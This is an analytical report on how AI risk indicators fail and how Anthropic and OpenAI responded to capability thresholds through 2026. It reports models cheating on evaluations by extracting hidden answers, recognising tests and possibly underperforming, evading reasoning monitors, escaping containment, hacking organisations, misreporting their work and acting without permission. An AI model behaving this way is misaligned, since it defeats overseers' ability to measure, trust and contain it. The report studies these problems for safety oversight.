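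The system raised 10,453 alarms. Automatic rules sent 243 to people and left software to track the rest, which the researchers present as a 43-fold reduction in work. But 220 of the 243 came from stray files that the simulation had mistakenly counted as documents, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The researchers had also given most monitors a fixed severity level beforehand, so the rules mainly followed those choices.

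The researchers, most of whom work for Reins AI, tested one deliberately immature system on artificial data. Errors in real systems may be less completely hidden, especially if the faults appear only with certain inputs. The planted errors are still the most useful part of the design, because without them the researchers could not have known that the monitors, despite raising thousands of alarms, were missing every mistake in the accounts.

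## What makes an indicator stop working?

An indicator can track a risk well for a year or two and then stop tracking it, even if the test hasn't changed. Models become too capable for the test to measure, find ways around it, or learn to recognise it. METR's time horizon has had several of these problems, and METR has published a good deal about them.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It rates each task by how long a human expert takes to do it. To find out, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

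P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model should succeed half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours should complete 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also applies only to the kind of work tested. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on those tasks, so a threshold in hours has to specify the type of task.

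To find where the curve passes 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each give 30 results, but these are far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Five tasks therefore provide little more than five observations, and a fault in one can move the measured success rate by 20 percentage points. The test had reached saturation by May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

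In the earlier example, a developer fears models that can do 40-hour tasks, tests every six months and expects ability to double every four months. It should set its trigger at about 14 hours, which METR's tasks can still measure. But at that pace, a model goes from 14 hours to 16, where the indicator becomes unreliable, in about three weeks. A developer that waited for a reading of 40 hours would be relying on a part of the curve with almost no data.

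The human times are uncertain too, which affects readings well below 16 hours. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR counts only the people who finished a task, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, accounted for these failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and got horizons 28–47% higher. For a model measured at 12 hours, METR's correction gives about 8 hours and ErnestScribbler's gives 15 to 18, so a trigger at 14 hours would fire only under ErnestScribbler's.

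The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which could not be checked with the available data. On this evidence, a developer can be more confident about the size of its buffer than about which side of the threshold a particular model is on.

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, which gave tighter estimates for recent models. But people have to do these tasks too. If three experts each attempted 30 new tasks of 40 hours, they would need 3,600 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, doubling the length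 of the tasks in the test keeps it useful for only about four more months.

METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It also added more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

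Open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement and resemble research more closely than tasks scored by whether a program runs, but they can't be scored automatically. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A developer that used them for a trigger would also have to decide in advance whose judgement of "the bar" counts.

### One model, three horizons

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret set of checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public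 model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

The result depended on how METR handled these attempts. The last column shows whether a trigger set at 40 hours would fire if the developer used the central estimate.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Does not fire |
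| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – | Fires |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting the attempts as failures implies that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows to be true. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model with skills it did not use. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

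Cheating can also reveal a different ability. A model that breaks into the hidden part of a programming test has failed the programming task, but it has also found and exploited a weakness, which a cybersecurity indicator should detect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have been looking for information about a scorer. A developer that records such attempts only as failures loses evidence about another of its triggers.

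METR fell back on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art in software and research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This reasoning is persuasive when a threshold seems far away, but it would be much less persuasive for a close one, because the trend shows only what a typical new model can do, and a trigger is needed most for a model that departs from the trend. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

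To catch cheating, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then has several people review them and decide the scores. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is a long time for a developer waiting to release a model. Better instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

Reviewers can identify attempts in which a model cheated, but the developer still has to decide how to score them, and should do so before testing. Counting them as failures is sensible for a chart of progress. For a safety trigger, there is a good argument for acting if any reasonable way of scoring them puts the model over the threshold. This rule would cause some false alarms. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have set off a 40-hour trigger even though METR thought its abilities were unremarkable for the time.

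### Errors in the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that decide whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

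A model that scores above about 84% must therefore have passed some problems whose tests reject correct answers, perhaps by luck or perhaps because it had memorized the particular solution that the tests accept. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so near the top of the scale a higher score could reflect more memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

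OpenAI's sample could reveal errors that make scores too low, but it was poorly suited to finding errors that make them too high, because it left out the problems that models usually passed. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench's tests. An auditor who wants to know whether a score is too high or too low overall has to examine the problems that models usually pass as well as the ones they don't.

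METR's measurements have contained mistakes too. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task collections used to measure the time horizon, caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by 16%. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Either mistake could put a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold.

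Audits find faulty problems in a benchmark, but they take specialists' time, and repairing the benchmark makes its new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80%, but none of the 82 faulty ones. If the developer deletes the faulty problems, the same model scores about 96%. A threshold set before the repair would then be far too low, so the developer has to reset it and retest older models to compare them. Switching to another benchmark doesn't avoid this work. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, in 2026.

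### Testers who do not try hard enough

A sound test can still give too low a score if the testers do too little to draw out what the model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to gaps of this kind, such as not taking the best of several attempts. It had disclosed them in an internal report and began to track such gaps systematically, but its public account gave no figure for how much the missing techniques would have changed the scores.

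The effect of repeated attempts can be very large. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

This matters for misuse if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run each candidate attack to see whether it works, but a novice with ten laboratory procedures may be unable to pick out the good one. The result also depends on what the tester counts. A model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure is more relevant to a developer worried about a hacker who can keep trying, and the second to an airline that wants reliable customer service.

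Agents also fail because of the software around them. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools can account for more than half of an agent's failures, and such an agent might do much better with different tools. METR tries out the software and settings on a small group of tasks, then runs the model on a larger, separate group to avoid tailoring the set-up to the tasks used for the results. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to the company's own agent software, the model's unedited reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model, evidently one with fewer safeguards.

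Good elicitation requires skilled work, computing power and access that only the developer can grant. Testers need it mainly when a model scores low, because a weak test may have missed what the model can do. If a model passes the threshold even in a careless test, more effort is unlikely to bring its score back below the threshold, so the developer can respond straight away. If testers can't improve their elicitation, the developer can lower the threshold instead. For example, a team that thinks better methods might double a model's time horizon could halve the trigger from 14 hours to 7, though this would cause more false alarms.

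### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. Such a model may behave better than in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Apollo Research and OpenAI followed a model through one training run and found that signs of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Newer models show more evaluation awareness. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as "already highly evaluation aware". These measurements come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. They may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

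When a model behaves differently in tests it recognises, the harm to an indicator depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 0.8%, which is still a useful estimate. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate.

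Testing for dangerous knowledge has a similar difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold in biology. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. The scores alone cannot show why the results differed. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed the tests and held back, whether or not it "chose" to. The difference could also come from the evaluators using different tests, or from OpenAI's changes to what the model refuses to do, which could lower some scores if the testers did not remove the refusals.

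Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of issues that could have made the results misleading.

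This remedy works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because punishing a model for bad thoughts could teach it to hide them. OpenAI gives up an easy way to make the reasoning look better so that the reasoning stays readable. Even so, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

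GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be *more* worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misconduct could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding misconduct better. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish the two, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

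Another remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work, for example by building them from tasks that users have given the model. Such tests take longer to prepare and can expose users' private material. They are also limited for severe dangers, because testers cannot give a model a real opportunity to attack a power grid.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually shortened to "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target." For AI indicators, it matters greatly whether a developer uses the score to select models or to train them.

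Choosing a model by its test score doesn't change the models, but it favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all equally dangerous, and a danger test whose random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points below the true value. If the developer releases the version with that score, it is choosing a model that looks safest only because of measurement error. The developer can correct for this with little effort by testing the chosen version again on fresh tasks and using only the second score.

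Training a model on a test can make its score misleading, and repeating the same test will not reveal the problem. The model can learn the answers, or the habits that a grader rewards, without gaining the ability that the test was supposed to measure. It can also learn to fail a test for a dangerous ability that it still has. If a developer trained a model to give wrong answers to a known set of questions about viruses, the score would fall, but the model might still help someone who asked about the same subject in other words. Similarly, some heart drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but did not save patients.

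Developers can distort an indicator without intending to. The LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* points out that most time horizons in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all with publicly known subjects. A developer that collected training data on those subjects could raise its model's time horizon considerably, perhaps inadvertently. A commenter replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other data. That is a fair defence of the trend, but a trigger depends on the result for a single model, and with only 14 tasks in that range, a little targeted training could change that result.

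The standard remedy is a *held-out* test, which developers cannot see or train on. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests an openly available model, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data. But outsiders cannot check hidden tasks for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Confidential audits would reduce this problem. A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer that sees its scores after every training run can keep whatever changes raised them, even if it never sees the questions.

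### When nobody can read the indicator

A developer may have to decide about a model before these remedies are finished, while its test is still saturated or in dispute. It can then treat the indicator as having fired, which is worthwhile if the danger seemed likely enough without the test. In the earlier example, a response costs 1 unit and prevents 80% of a 50-unit loss, so responding is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2.5%.

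| Probability of danger without a usable test | Expected cost with a response | Expected cost without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If 5% of the models that trigger the indicator are dangerous, the developer should respond every time, even though 19 of every 20 responses will be to a harmless model. If only 1% are dangerous, responding every time would cost more than twice as much as it saves. A rule of always responding is therefore sensible for near dangers but too strict for remote ones.

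A rule that triggers the response by default when a test is saturated also gives developers a reason to replace the test, since they need one that works to avoid unnecessary protections. Without that rule, a developer that wants to avoid crossing the threshold has little reason to pay for a harder test.

Anthropic adopted a mild version of this default for automated research, where it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Its policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A company can reasonably write a report each time its tests become unclear. But if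 the same default applied to a pause in training, every saturated test would stop training until somebody built a better test.

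## What happened when AI models neared or crossed a threshold?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that a model had reached, or might have reached, one of their thresholds. In the earliest cases, neither company was sure, but both applied stronger protections because their tests could no longer rule out the danger.

### Precautions in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the protections its policy then called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. That is an uplift ratio of about 2.5, higher than the 2.1 and 1.5 that Anthropic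 had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for earlier models, but it did not claim that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it.

Anthropic called the step precautionary, but its rules left it little choice. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood that month, the company could deploy a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might already have crossed the threshold could hardly meet that condition. If a model did not meet it, the company had to put the ASL-3 protections in place and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need stronger ones.

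The protections against misuse broadly followed a plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024 without committing to its details. The plan had four layers: vetting for users who need looser rules, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but the standard Anthropic met at launch was easier to meet than the one it had previously promised.

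OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it still applied the safeguards that the framework requires before deployment. These included training the model to refuse more requests and monitoring its conversations for dangerous biology.

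The novice laboratory trial held that summer is the best available evidence on whether these were false alarms. It found no significant effect, so both alarms might have been false, but it could not rule out a doubling. Acting without certainty was reasonable because the damage from a single missed case would probably far outweigh the burden of the protections.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 announcement of its rewritten policy, Anthropic says it had planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act. Being unable to rule out a danger is a good enough reason for a company to protect its own model, but it is much weaker evidence for persuading someone who doubts the danger.

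### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. This was again a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI added monitoring and offered vetted security professionals easier access to the model's cyber abilities.

This time, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, disputed that OpenAI had kept its promise. It agreed with OpenAI about the level the model should be treated as having reached, but alleged that the framework also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour inside the company, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it had meant this requirement only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex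 could do. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

Six months later, on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, had reached the next cybersecurity threshold, Critical. It had not yet released the model. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses requests for advanced hacking help.

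Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. In August, it stopped the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls and let the rest continue. This fulfilled the commitment only if the strengthened controls were good enough, and OpenAI judged that itself.

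OpenAI's admission also came late, because the threshold was meant to protect the development process and staff were already working with Astra by August 7. OpenAI had gone from High to Critical in about seven months, so a test with a wide buffer would have had to trigger a warning within weeks or months of the first High designation.

### Anthropic rewords its research threshold

Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for automated AI research four times between March 2025 and July 2026.

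| Date | Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2.1 | *AI R&D-4*: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research. A separate, higher level covers a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The doubling refers to progress in what AI can do, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
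| July 2026 | 3.4 | The new pace must be double both the pace expected without AI and the fastest pace sustained without it |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic admitted that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. That day, it also published the sabotage report it had promised.

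Two weeks later, the new policy replaced AI R&D-4 with the doubling of progress, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic removed the old threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it. One argument for the change is that an AI that can do a junior researcher's job is not dangerous in itself, while much faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. But a company that moves a threshold when a model gets close will seem to be avoiding the consequences, even if the new threshold is better.

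Anthropic issued the April clarification because readers understood the new wording in two ways. "Doubling the rate of progress" could have meant that researchers get twice as much done or that AI systems improve twice as fast. Anthropic chose the second meaning and said that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. The two measures can differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR this autumn that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be much too high, but even a figure several times lower would still be well above two.

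### How much of the work does Claude lead?

In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of progress. It also published the R&D Automation Index, a new measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully on its own. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of work at AL4 or above rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

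A large rise in this share does not by itself double the pace of research. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor of *k*, and that the pace of progress depends only on how long the work takes. Then the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly but nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up much of the remaining work too. Doing 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast would be enough, and Anthropic reported that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. So the index was compatible with research going either less or more than twice as fast.

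The index has no threshold or response attached to it. It might still be a useful early warning, because it measures how researchers work now, while benchmark scores show the results of past research. Its weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and companies have no standard method for such ratings.

### Was the pace double?

Estimates of the acceleration rose over the autumn, although they do not all cover the same models or compare them with the same period.

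| Source | Estimated pace of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than double |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 times |
| A later Anthropic system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis of benchmark scores, November | About 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |

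Zinner describes the disagreement about the first two. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR found that the public report understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

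For its November estimate, METR had scores from three newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had only the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear only with the internal models, so an outsider could not have calculated the indicator correctly, however good their method.

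The threshold of 2 also lies near the middle of METR's interval. On the benchmark scores alone, the true pace was roughly as likely to be above the threshold as below it. METR concluded that more computing power did not explain the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of it. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so this condition was much easier to meet than the doubling itself.

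Many specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the novice laboratory trial, by contrast, the typical forecaster had expected AI to help more than it did. Because the errors go in opposite directions, developers have no simple way to correct expert forecasts before setting a threshold.

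After comparing the November report with Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. Her colleagues were more cautious. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise of a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood under its policy.

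### The threshold is met in a prospectus

Anthropic announced its answer five days later, in a document for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe the risks to its business. In its first filing, on October 26, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold.

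Anthropic said it based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that both can be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

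Acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence arrives late. If Anthropic had waited for a doubling to show up clearly in benchmark scores, the research that produced it would already have been finished. But someone with access to the scores can check an observed doubling, while a forecast also depends on assumptions about models that do not exist yet. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

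It is also hard to tell what Anthropic did because of the determination. Its plans for this threshold include an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical development work and uses AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also aims for its own staff and tools to find more jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic was already working towards these goals, and in the filing it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

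Some of the monitoring was running well before November. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked their actions before they took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or roughly 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and passed about 50 urgent cases a week to people. These figures show the scale of the monitoring, but not whether it caught what it should have.

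Anthropic's stricter requirement for outside review applies once a model counts as "highly capable" because it crossed this threshold. Anthropic says that the company as a whole has met the threshold, but it has not named a model that did, so it is unclear whether the requirement now applies. The same problem could arise with any trigger that measures a company's rate of progress but attaches its response to a particular model.

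### Stops without a capability threshold

Several of the most drastic responses of 2026 had causes other than a measured threshold. In June, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak of Fable. The model refused direct requests to hack a server, but when asked to fix a piece of code, it would find weaknesses that an attacker could then exploit. The government complained that Amodei had not taken the problem seriously enough.

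Mowshowitz, who opposed the shutdown, objects that two older models easily found the same weaknesses, and that no company could stop its model from finding such weaknesses without making it bad at writing secure code. Campos and colleagues suggest the number of jailbreaks as one key control indicator, but in this case nobody had decided in advance how many jailbreaks, or how serious a jailbreak, would justify taking a model offline. The shutdown was still in force a week later.

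The attack on Hugging Face in July led to the next round of pauses. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Shortly before these pauses, the company had said that Astra might be Critical, so the threshold may have contributed to them. But the pause in reinforcement learning covered more than one model, and the attack had exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its agents.

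Other companies found similar incidents once they looked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse model had broken into another company after a testing firm set up an evaluation incorrectly. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

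OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. This did little damage by itself, but it was serious because the agent had escaped an environment meant to contain it, two months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

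By then, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alerts was a trigger of a kind for such events, but it covers only the activity that raised the alert. OpenAI chose to extend the pause to its other work on its most capable models, though no published rule required it to.

### A shelved model and a delayed one

On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models covered by the training pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls *scope authorization*. It would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

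OpenAI had measured both problems, but it had no published threshold for how much deception is too much. Its capability thresholds did not cover deceptiveness, which is a propensity rather than a capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. His explanation makes it hard to know how much safety mattered, since a company might withhold a model that misreports its own work because it is a poor product or because it is a risk. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, and by November it was reporting test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

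Anthropic's delay was the least connected to any single measurement. On November 30, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for the industry to slow down, though he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that, as a first step, Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

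Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, as part of its plans for the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

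Amodei said the delay came from Anthropic wanting to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. The company had stated 20 days earlier that it had met its research threshold. This may well have influenced him, but the policy does not prescribe a delay for crossing that threshold.

A six-week delay matters in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It has less effect on the acceleration itself. If Anthropic's progress were 1.9 times as fast as before and stopped completely for six weeks, the average over a year would still be about 1.7 times the old pace. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because work on existing models continues during the delay. The delay is useful mainly for the safety work that Anthropic completes before training starts.

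### What prompted each response

The table classifies each response by its most direct cause. "Predefined indicator" includes cases where a developer could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

| Date | Response | Cause | Did it stop or delay anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 | Predefined indicator | No |
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies High safeguards in biology | Predefined indicator | No |
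| February 2026 | OpenAI applies High safeguards in cybersecurity | Predefined indicator | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Predefined indicator | No |
| June 2026 | US government forces the shutdown of two Claude models | Judgement | Yes |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI strengthens controls on Astra and restricts access | Predefined indicator | In part |
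| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Incident | Yes |
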